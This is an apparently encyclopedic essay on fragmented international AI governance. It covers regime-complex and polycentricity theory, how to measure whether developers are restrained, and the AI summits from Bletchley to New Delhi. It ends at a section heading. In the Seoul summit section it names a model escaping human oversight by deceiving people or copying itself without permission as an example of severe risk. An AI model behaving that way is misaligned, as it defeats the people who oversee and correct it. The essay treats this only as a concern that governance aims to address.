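# Fragmented AI governance as a polycentric order

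## Regimes, regime complexes and polycentric order

AI governance is the collection of laws, agreements, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. For the most advanced systems, national governments, the European Union, US states, United Nations bodies, standards organisations and AI companies all make rules or promises about the same models, and none has authority over all the others.

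Can a patchwork of institutions restrain frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, or does that take one authority with power over them all? The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a think-tank paper, lists among the feared harms easier access to biological and nuclear weapons, and a "superintelligence" that acts against its makers' interests. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. Less than a year later, by Carnegie's account, the search for a single institution had faded, and many observers expected a set of overlapping institutions instead.

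### The Leviathan argument

The case for one authority is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651) the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another, because nobody can rely on anyone else's promise. Applied to advanced AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Each frontier developer, and each state that is home to one, gains by pressing ahead while its rivals hold back.
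2. No rival can trust the others to hold back, because a promise between rivals lasts only as long as it pays. (The patchwork tests this premise: much of it consists of such promises, and they now have a record.)
3. A single defector can do great harm, and the restraint of everyone else does not undo it.
4. Separate authorities, each with limited reach, will always leave some rival a way out. (The patchwork tests this premise too.)
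5. So only a common power, strong enough to compel every rival, can keep them from dangerous conduct.

Regulators' record is poor evidence of how much harm a lone defector could do, because that depends mostly on the technology. It is much better evidence of whether parties keep their promises and whether separate authorities leave gaps.

Hobbes was writing about people inside one country. AI companies are already subject to a sovereign. The US government could compel a developer in California, and the Chinese government could compel one in Hangzhou, but there is no common power above the governments. His argument therefore applies most strongly to relations between states, and it applies to companies mainly where their own government declines to act or fears falling behind another.

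### Cooperation without a sovereign

Political scientists call lasting cooperation between states a regime. The standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how members make collective choices. In world trade, for instance, a basic norm is that a country gives every member the terms it gives its most favoured partner, while a schedule of tariff cuts is a rule.

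A regime must be more than an arrangement that serves everyone's short-term interests. Krasner cites Robert Jervis on the Korean War, in which both sides kept to limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis refused to call this a regime, because the limits followed from short-term calculation and changed with it. By the same test, a safety pledge that developers keep only while it requires no sacrifice is not yet part of a regime.

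Whether rivals can form a regime depends on what they want. Suppose two rivals each choose to race or to hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the classic case in which a regime can help, because there is a joint gain to secure and rivals who accept reciprocity will give up something now, expecting the other side to do the same later.

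If each rival cares only about its lead over the other, mutual restraint and mutual racing both give a lead of 0, so neither side has a reason to prefer restraint and there is nothing to bargain over. This is why Krasner holds that regimes "cannot be relevant for zero-sum situations", and why, following Jervis, he finds few of them in military security. If a race would instead be a disaster for both, worth say −10 to each, each would rather give way than end up in one (game theorists call this chicken). Arthur Stein, another contributor to Krasner's volume, argues that a regime can matter in this case too. Much of the disagreement over AI governance is about which of these games developers and governments think they are playing.

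Susan Strange, writing in the same volume, thought even this too generous to regimes. She argued that such arrangements collapse easily when bargaining power or national interest shifts, and that the word "regime" hides the interests behind them. Her objection is hard to dismiss for AI, where a company may pledge only what it already meant to do.

### From regimes to regime complexes

Many problems fall under several regimes. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor found international rules on who may own plant genes in five places, including the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the UN biodiversity convention and a treaty on the rights of plant breeders. They called this a regime complex, meaning a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Because there is no hierarchy,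 governments have no agreed ranking to follow when rules from different forums contradict each other. Raustiala and Victor expected governments to use whichever forum suited them, to write broad rules that avoid open contradiction, and to work out what the rules meant while carrying them out.

Orsini, Morin and Young (2013) define a regime complex somewhat more strictly, as at least three regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and interactions that may cause problems. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) adopt this definition in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

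Climate policy is the standard example of a regime complex. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe a scale from a single institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to scattered bodies with hardly any links. A regime complex lies between these extremes, with parts that are connected but have no overall design. Nearly every state belongs to the UN climate convention, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Other efforts developed alongside the convention. The United States started a six-country partnership on low-carbon technology and then a forum of the largest emitters, the World Bank set up funds, Western governments competed for bilateral deals with China, and California adopted its own limits on emissions.

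Some parts of the complex did more good than their makers had planned. Keohane and Victor cite studies which concluded that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had a much bigger effect on warming gases than Kyoto did. But Cihon and colleagues recount that from 1987 the treaty also encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, in place of the chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments took nearly thirty years to amend the treaty to deal with hydrofluorocarbons. Until then, one part of the complex worked against the purpose of another, and no body had the authority to stop it.

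Keohane and Victor prefer a climate regime complex to any comprehensive regime that governments could realistically agree on, mainly because it adapts more easily when much is uncertain. But they say it must meet standards of coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and "epistemic quality" (roughly, how well it rests on sound knowledge). A loose structure is not better simply because it is loose.

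### What makes an order polycentric

"Regime complex" describes a structure, whether or not it works. "Polycentric order" is a stronger term that applies when many independent decision centres take account of one another and produce order among themselves.

The idea of polycentricity entered political science through a debate about American city government. Reformers thought the many overlapping local governments in metropolitan areas were chaotic and wasteful, and wanted to merge them. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that these governments might work as a system. The centres in such a system are formally independent but, as quoted on the Tufts University page *Polycentrism*, "take each other into account in competitive relationships", make contracts and cooperate, or turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) gives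 the example of the FBI, which does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police even though their territories overlap.

Ostrom also admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the centres' need for a general system of rules within which to adjust to one another. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Ostrom credits with the term, had stressed this need. Polanyi's model was the market, where buyers and sellers take no orders from above but depend on laws of property and contract. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, include this requirement in their definition, which calls for an "overarching set of rules".

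A regime complex can fail any of the four conditions for polycentric order. First, the centres must be independent, so that none dominates the rest. The bodies in a regime complex are usually independent on paper, but a powerful state may have strong influence in several at once. Second, the centres must adjust to one another. Separate bodies can operate without doing so, as the ozone and climate treaties did over hydrofluorocarbons. Third, they must share general rules that someone has a reason to enforce, but the definition of a regime complex requires neither the rules nor the reason to enforce them. Fourth, they need a way to settle conflicts. An American city can take a dispute with its neighbour to court, but two governments that disagree about how to treat an AI model have no court whose judgment both must accept.

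Ostrom also required that each unit of government match the scale of the effects it deals with, as a town's fire brigade does, for a polycentric system to perform efficiently. This is hard to achieve for AI because the effects of a powerful model may reach every country, and no global body can bind its developer.

The number of centres therefore tells us little about whether they form a system. In 1961, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote that whether formally independent centres make up an interdependent system "is an empirical question in particular cases", a passage quoted by the political scientist McGinnis. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources, also saw that the results could vary. *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2010 account of her own research, begins with California's polycentric water industry and describes the arrangements people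 build at many scales as capable of "destructive and perverse outcomes" as well as productive ones. In another article that year, which Cihon and colleagues summarise, she argued for polycentric approaches on the grounds that many centres can start work at different scales without waiting for a global deal, try different policies and learn from the results.

Vincent Ostrom also answered Hobbes's claim that a country has one system of law only if some person or group has the final say over it. Ostrom replied that whoever has the final say is above the law, and nobody can hold them to a constitution. He doubted that a single command structure would work well in any case, since those at the top become overloaded and those below tell them what they want to hear. His alternative was the American system, which divides authority among several bodies that can check one another.

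Ostrom's argument is a strong answer to the claim that law always needs a single ultimate authority. It is less useful for AI governance, because his main examples come from inside one country, with one constitution and working courts. Governments that compete over AI share no constitution and largely lack the common rules and courts that hold his system together.

### The parts of the patchwork

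Most parts of AI governance are recent. One is the safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Another is the company safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

| Part | Who acts | On whom | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from the UK's in November 2023 onwards | Governments, with companies invited | States, and developers that sign pledges | No |
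| Intergovernmental principles and codes | UN bodies, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7 | Mainly states; the G7's code of conduct addresses developers | No |
| Safety institutes | National governments | Developers that give them access to models | Mostly no |
| Technical standards | Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization | Any company that adopts them | Only where a law or contract requires them |
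| Company safety frameworks | Frontier developers | Themselves | Only where a law holds the company to them |
| EU AI Act | The European Union | Developers that offer AI in the EU | Yes, with fines |
| US state laws | State legislatures | Developers that a law covers | Yes |
| Chinese AI regulations | The Chinese government | Companies that offer AI services in China | Yes |
| Export controls on AI chips | The United States and some allies | Chip sellers and, through them, developers abroad | Yes, on the sellers |

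Most binding AI rules apply only within one territory or market, and the global parts of the order are not binding. Cihon and colleagues describe the general problem as a dilemma of breadth and depth, in which an agreement rarely both attracts many members and makes strict demands of them. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators settled for national pledges with few legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

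Unlike the other arrangements, chip controls are a hard restraint, meaning a limit that holds whether or not the restrained party agrees to it. They constrain developers in countries that never consented to them. They come closest to what a Leviathan would do, but the governments that impose them also compete in AI, which is unusual for a common power.

### How scholars classify it

Most academic work on fragmented AI governance treats it as a regime complex. In an early paper from 2020, Cihon and colleagues described AI governance as fragmented, meaning a patchwork of bodies that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. They wrote that it was "unclear if the different bodies covering AI issues will self-organise or collide". They advised monitoring whether the bodies' rules contradict one another, whether the bodies actively try to work together, and whether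 anyone moves to fill the gaps. Tracking these is close to asking whether a regime complex is becoming a polycentric order.

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI governance arrangements along five dimensions. They found that the arrangements combine general and sector-specific rules, are highly decentralised, rely more on soft law (guidelines and declarations that no court enforces), are mostly public rather than private, and cover both military and civilian matters. They concluded that "regime complex" was the best description. A Council of Europe inventory they used attributes 166 initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities. The tendency towards soft law has since weakened because the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, has become binding law.

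Carnegie's paper predicts a regime complex for AI because different tasks need different institutions, some of those tasks suit only a small group of countries, and treaties take too long. It also warns that, without a central coordinator, the parts may leave gaps or duplicate one another, and a dissatisfied state can set up a rival body to undermine an existing one. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, a little more cautiously describes "nascent and partially overlapping governance arrangements" that together resemble a regime complex.

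This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. Geith co-wrote the Tallberg article, which relies on Cihon, Maas and Kemp for its finding that AI governance is strongly decentralised. More importantly, the agreement concerns structure. Calling the patchwork a regime complex means that its parts overlap and none ranks above the others, which hardly anyone disputes. The term does not imply that the parts adjust to one another or restrain anybody.

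Max (2025) dissents in *High vs. Low AGI*, arguing that the regime complex label fits only half of advanced AI. A regime complex governs a single issue area, and Max divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above human level across many fields, into two. "Low" AGI is the commercial kind. Companies sell it, regulators and engineers meet to discuss concrete problems, and overlapping institutions govern it much as regime complex theory describes. "High" AGI belongs to armies and intelligence services. Max sees no shared problem there that several institutions govern from different angles, only opposed security structures with incompatible aims, such as the military AI programmes of NATO and China. On this view, proposals for a comprehensive regime across both areas face obstacles that better institutional design cannot remove.

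Max is surely right that the civilian patchwork is little guide to what happens inside classified programmes, and the argument fits Krasner's point about zero-sum contests. Its weakness is how sharply it separates the civilian and security spheres. Max supports this separation by analogy with the EU and Russia, which traded energy for years despite a deep political quarrel. But the EU gave up most of its Russian gas after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so trade was less sheltered from politics than the analogy requires. The separation looks even weaker in AI. Max accepts that techniques and skilled people move from commercial laboratories into state programmes, and that governments can bring a commercial product into the security sphere by decree, as the United States did with advanced chips in October 2022.

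There is also some historical evidence that military rivals can build institutions together. Tallberg and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, including the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. The talks on autonomous weapons under a UN convention have been less successful. They bring rival powers together to discuss military AI, but Cihon and colleagues found them so slow that frustrated campaigners were threatening to take the issue elsewhere. Security regimes seem to be rare and hard to build, but possible, and the premise that rivals cannot trust one another has the most support in military AI.

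## What would count as evidence that developers are restrained

People who argue over whether AI governance works often have different kinds of evidence in mind. Four are easy to confuse:

- Activity: rules, pledges or institutions exist.
- Compliance: developers' conduct matches the rules.
- Added effect: developers behave differently from how they would have behaved without the rules.
- Reduced risk: serious harm has become less likely.

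Companies can ignore a law, or comply with one that only describes what they already do. A rule can also change conduct without preventing the harm it targets. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members fully complied with its commission's catch quotas. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

Reduced risk matters most but is the hardest to measure, because the worst harms are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a rule halves it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82% without the rule (0.98¹⁰) and about 90% with it (0.99¹⁰). A decade without one would be only about 1.1 times as likely with the rule, so it would be very weak evidence that the rule worked. Researchers therefore mostly have to study developers'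 conduct and argue separately that this conduct makes harm less likely.

### What counting rules can establish

Activity is the easiest of the four to measure. Digital Policy Alert tracks digital policy and enforcement developments in more than 50 markets (Fritz and Giardini, 2025, *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*). A count of its entries can show that governments are busy, which are busiest, and whether regulators have begun to use their powers.

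The tracker's count of policy developments is a poor measure of how much law there is. The tracker follows each policy through its life cycle, so one law may produce several developments between proposal and enforcement, and a decision to delay or repeal a rule also counts as a development. Comparisons over time need care as well. The handbook's February 2025 update added eight African countries and a new type of policy instrument, which raises the count even if governments do nothing new.

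The items also differ widely in legal force. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) contrasts Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contained no legally binding requirements, with the EU AI Act, which carries financial penalties. Both governments call their approach AI regulation. Even if researchers weight the items carefully, a record of government actions cannot show how any developer responded.

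### Why high compliance can mean shallow rules

A 1990s argument about treaties is the best guide to the gap between compliance and added effect. Several scholars, who became known as the managerial school, found that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that managing problems as they arose was the way to get more cooperation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding that states comply with treaties but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break. A good record of compliance may therefore mean only that most treaties require states to make "modest departures from what they would have done" otherwise.

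Their analogy is about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so she has learned very little unless she accounts for the difficulty of the music.

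For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show why depth matters. Each country gains in the short run by cheating on an agreed cut, and the other can respond by abandoning the cut for a while. In simplified form, the treaty holds if

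gain from cheating once ≤ loss per period of punishment × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where n is the number of punishment periods and δ is how much a country values the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cut gets deeper, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. Even permanent punishment counts for only 19 periods of losses (0.95 ÷ 0.05), and in the model it can support a cut of about 37% at most.

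By the same logic, developers should be much more willing to keep a promise to publish a document than one to give up a commercial lead. A developer that believes one breach would put it permanently ahead expects a very large gain, and later punishment may not hurt it at all.

Suppose ten AI developers sign a pledge to publish a safety framework, and a year later nine have done so. Six of the nine had published one before the pledge, and two more had already announced that they would. Compliance is nine in ten, but the pledge can account for at most one of the nine frameworks, and perhaps for none, since the ninth developer may have acted because a large customer insisted.

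That upper limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two announcements were independent of the pledge. If the developers made them because they knew the pledge was coming, its effect began before anybody signed. The second is that all eight would have kept to their plans without the pledge. A pledge can stop a company from dropping a policy it already has, and a count of new frameworks doesn't include that effect.

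Chayes and Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues were answering, take a more generous view of compliance. They argue that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance with treaties, so it is a starting assumption either that states generally keep their agreements or that they break them whenever it benefits them. They find the first assumption plausible and useful. In their view, states that fall short have often not decided to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed. In such cases, clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical help and more openness will do more good than punishment. Chayes and Chayes would also judge a treaty by whether compliance is "acceptable" given its purpose. They think compliance can be a fair first approximation of effectiveness, because people usually design treaties to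 reduce the problem they address.

Part of this applies well to AI. A developer may fail to test properly for a dangerous capability because nobody has a reliable test, and a fine would not produce one. But compliance is probably a worse guide to effectiveness for company safety frameworks than for treaties. A developer can write its framework alone, without the demands for concessions that governments face when they negotiate a treaty, so it has more freedom to choose commitments that are easy to keep.

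The approach of Downs and colleagues depends on knowing what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe. They suggest estimating it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend before then, and they admit that both estimates are crude. Both are even cruder for AI, where ordinary practice can change within months.

### Five tests of restraint

Researchers can still learn a good deal from how a developer behaves when keeping a promise becomes inconvenient, and from comparisons with developers that made no promise. The table lists five tests and the most useful records for each.

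| Test | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did the conduct cost the developer something? | Delayed or cancelled releases, withheld features, lost sales, internal documents from the time of the decision |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Policies and announcements from before the rule, conduct of similar developers outside its reach |
| Did it last when rivals moved ahead? | Successive versions of a policy, release dates before and after a rival's launch |
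| Could outsiders check it? | Tests by people with access to the model, audits, regulators' findings, court documents |
| Did it cover those who refused to join? | Conduct of developers that did not sign, evidence of what they could no longer buy, sell or release |

A developer's sacrifice is good evidence of restraint only if safety was the reason for it. A company that delays a model may cite safety when the product was unfinished, so an internal document from before the delay is better evidence than an announcement after it. A safeguard that requires little sacrifice may still reduce risk considerably, but it is weak evidence of what the developer will do when safety requires a large one.

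The strongest evidence on whether a developer would have acted the same way without a rule comes from comparing its conduct in markets with and without that rule. If it withholds a product or adds a safeguard only where the law requires it, most other explanations can be ruled out. But this comparison can miss a rule's effect when that effect is largest, because a developer may find it simpler to follow the strictest rule everywhere, which leaves no difference between markets.

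Most of the time, a promise is not seriously tested. Chayes and Chayes cite Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt. AI pledges have existed for only a few years, so there will be few hard cases, and one developer's decision in the weeks after a rival's launch may be better evidence of restraint than years of routine compliance.

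Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who choose which tests to describe, how to define a failure and when to publish, and who have an obvious interest in a good result. Even honest reports can mislead, because a developer that looks hard for safety incidents will find more of them than one that barely looks. A low count may therefore mean that the company is safe or that it did not look carefully. Outside checks reduce this problem if the outsiders can see the model and publish what they find without the company's permission. These checks may also change developers' conduct directly, since Chayes and Chayes expect a high chance of discovery to deter violations even when no sanction follows.

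The best existing studies of company compliance compare developers' conduct with their written promises. These studies cannot on their own show whether developers that refused to join a pledge are restrained, because those developers made no promises to compare with their conduct. This matters for the Leviathan argument, which depends on the harm that a single defector can do. If nine developers hold back and the tenth releases the dangerous model, the pledge may have changed what nine companies did and still left the public almost as exposed as before. A hard restraint such as a chip control can restrain a developer without its consent, but researchers still have to show that the developer did not get the chips some other way.

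### Monitoring the order as a whole

These tests apply to one rule or one developer at a time. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring the institutions together, under three headings.

Conflict is how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict or undermine one another over time. Coordination covers how the bodies work together, such as through formal liaison and joint projects, and whether their rules reinforce each other. Catalyst refers to whether the bodies organise themselves to fill gaps before the gaps cause trouble. In 2020, the listed gaps included AI-enabled cyberwarfare and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

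The proposal combines surveys of experts and practitioners with network analysis and language software. The network analysis would trace citations between documents to find clusters of institutions and the bodies at their centre. The software would compare statements and meeting minutes and flag where they support or contradict each other. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board, which coordinates the UN system, could regularly review the results as a basis for a democratic decision on whether to centralise further.

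Nobody appears to have carried out the whole scheme. The nearest attempt at the coordination part is *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) describe in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. It sorts governance instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and finds that the number of layers grew from eight to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. It also plots the instruments by theme and traces which are foundations ("anchors") and which build on them ("hooks"). For example, the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process is an anchor for instruments on risk management and a hook where it connects to the EU AI Act's transparency duties. A separate comparison of 21 instruments with the risks they cover partly answers the catalyst question.

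The draft argues that well-connected instruments can keep the system coherent without becoming alike. That may be right, but connections between documents are not evidence that companies are restrained. Participants at an April 2026 meeting on the draft asked for the mapping to capture what is working to reduce risk, which would be a different and much harder project. The original scheme has the same limit, because bodies that publish only vague principles will rarely contradict one another and can cite each other freely. They could do well on both conflict and coordination while no developer changes anything.

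### The risk of false reassurance

Weak rules could do harm if people mistake them for protection. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that loose use of the word "regulation" can give the public a false sense of safety. AI Now Institute's *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* describes a more concrete danger in the United States, where a federal law could require some basic disclosures and stop the states from requiring more. Such a law would block stronger state rules even if it misled no one.

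The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the fullest version of the worry in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026). He compares non-binding declarations to money, arguing that each one loses value if institutions keep issuing them without matching power to enforce them. Unlike in Aesop's fable, the wolf in Floridi's version is real every time. The villagers stop listening because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning.

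He calls the result a "governance illusion". The public and many political leaders see a lot of activity and assume that somebody is in charge. Campaigners and experts know better, but they spend their limited time on panels and drafts, and governments can answer their demands for binding law by pointing to the process under way.

The mechanism is plausible, but Floridi's evidence for it is thin. He cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings when nothing followed, but applying findings about false alarms to declarations without enforcement is a considerable stretch. He also lists harmful government systems in places that had adopted AI ethics principles, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. But Australia published its AI ethics principles in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme's automated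 phase began, so the principles can hardly have made anyone complacent about it.

The main reply is that soft rules can become law, and Floridi accepts that some do. Decades of non-binding frameworks preceded the EU's data protection regulation, and the EU AI Act drew on earlier ethics guidelines that he helped to write. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. He gives four signs that a text is iterative: a review mechanism or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, specific duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He argues that a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though one with all four may still not lead to binding rules.

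Based on these signs, he judges the declarations of the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits to be substitutive, and considers only the OECD's AI principles arguably iterative. He doubts that the world as a whole can follow the European path, because data protection had a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, and global AI governance mostly lacks all three.

Floridi says he would be wrong if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the declarations. In his history of the digital industry, companies produced codes and advisory boards from 2004 to 2019 with little effect on their conduct, and binding European laws brought the remedy. The codes may have delayed those laws, or their visible failure may have built the case for them. Drafting histories can help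 decide between these explanations. If a law takes its requirements from an earlier pledge, that is evidence that pledges can harden into law. Floridi's view gains support if a government cites a pledge as its reason not to legislate.

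## Summits, United Nations bodies and other intergovernmental pledges

Since 2023, governments have made most of their international promises about AI in four steps, and each can fail:

1. Governments meet, often with companies and researchers in the room. This achieves little if a government that is home to important developers stays away, or attends and does not sign.
2. They agree on a text. The least willing government can weaken the wording until it is acceptable, or refuse to sign.
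3. They commission a report, create a body or schedule another meeting. The work can lapse if nobody is responsible for finishing it, or if the next host prefers another subject.
4. They rely on reputation for compliance. A government that breaks its word is supposed to lose the trust of the others, but this works only if the promise is specific enough for somebody to notice the breach.

Another difficulty is that companies build the models, so a pledge between governments affects a developer only if its own government passes the obligation on or the developer makes a promise of its own.

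### The four summits

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Attendance was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The British government invited China, which the Carnegie Endowment called prudent. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed to the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each country would write its own policies in response.

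The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 produced two main texts, both included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial talks but did not join the agreement.

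The ministers' statement contains the most specific promise of the series. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Their two examples of severe risk were a model meaningfully helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and a model escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

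The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 ended without the planned thresholds. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the final statement, in which the signatories commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention the plan for thresholds. This is the best available test of whether concern for reputation makes governments keep such promises. Twenty-seven named countries and the EU had publicly stated a goal with a date, and none of them seems to have suffered for missing it. They had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals, so they would not be breaking their word if none appeared.

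Paris was also much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS describes a shift in emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI, and reports that France announced more than €109 billion in investment at the summit. China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The US government reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

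Some European officials were so disappointed that they told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end. India held the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

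The New Delhi declaration was easy to endorse. The governments mostly "take note" of projects such as a charter on wider access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, and they describe nearly all of these as voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His government could consistently endorse the declaration because it required nothing of the United States. The British endorsement is harder to explain, because the declaration contains even less on national security than the Paris statement that Britain had refused to sign a year before.

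| Summit text | Who agreed | Missing major powers | Uses of "risk" | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | 18 | The International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | 21 | Plans for cooperation between safety institutes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs, by CSIS's count | US, UK | 1 | A platform for public-interest AI, founded by nine countries |
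| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations | None | 0 | Voluntary platforms and guides |

### From safety to access

The usual account of these summits is that governments lost interest in safety and turned to economic opportunity. The texts support the claim about safety fairly well. "Risk", counted in the table with its plural and compounds, almost disappears after Seoul. "Safety" appears twelve times in the body of the Bletchley declaration, four times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The later texts are shorter, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in both words.

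The summits promoted AI's opportunities from the start. The Bletchley declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. At Seoul, governments gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. The main change after Seoul was therefore that later summits dropped the subject of risk, and they replaced it with more than economic growth. Most of the New Delhi declaration concerns access to computing resources, skills, science and energy use. Only one of its seven themes is growth, which it pairs with "social good".

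At least three factors could explain the change. Carnegie observed in 2024 that policy discussions in the Global South tended to focus on AI's potential for development, so a larger summit was likely to have a different agenda even if no government had changed its position. France and India both wanted investment, and Nolan reports that the New Delhi summit closed with a $200 billion boost. The United States also had a new government by the time of the Paris summit. Four summits are too few to separate these causes. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsers tripled and the few demands in the early texts disappeared. This pattern matches the dilemma Cihon and colleagues described, in which an agreement gains members by demanding less.

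Concern about dangerous AI continued outside the official texts. CSIS found that participants at side events in Paris discussed the loss of human control over AI, while many civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were extremely disappointed by the Paris statement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

### The International AI Safety Report

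The most useful product of the summits is probably the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chairs it. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report a week before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates have also appeared, including one on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025).

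Governments have unusually little control over the text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line. That procedure is slow and can weaken the findings, but afterwards no government can easily disown them. Because no government has to agree with the AI report, it can be quicker and franker, but no government is committed to it.

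The 2026 report found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, and that techniques for managing its risks were getting better but remained insufficient. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* notes. The United States backed the first report but declined to back the second. The process has the advantage of not requiring unanimous approval, so the experts could continue, but they did so without the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

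### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

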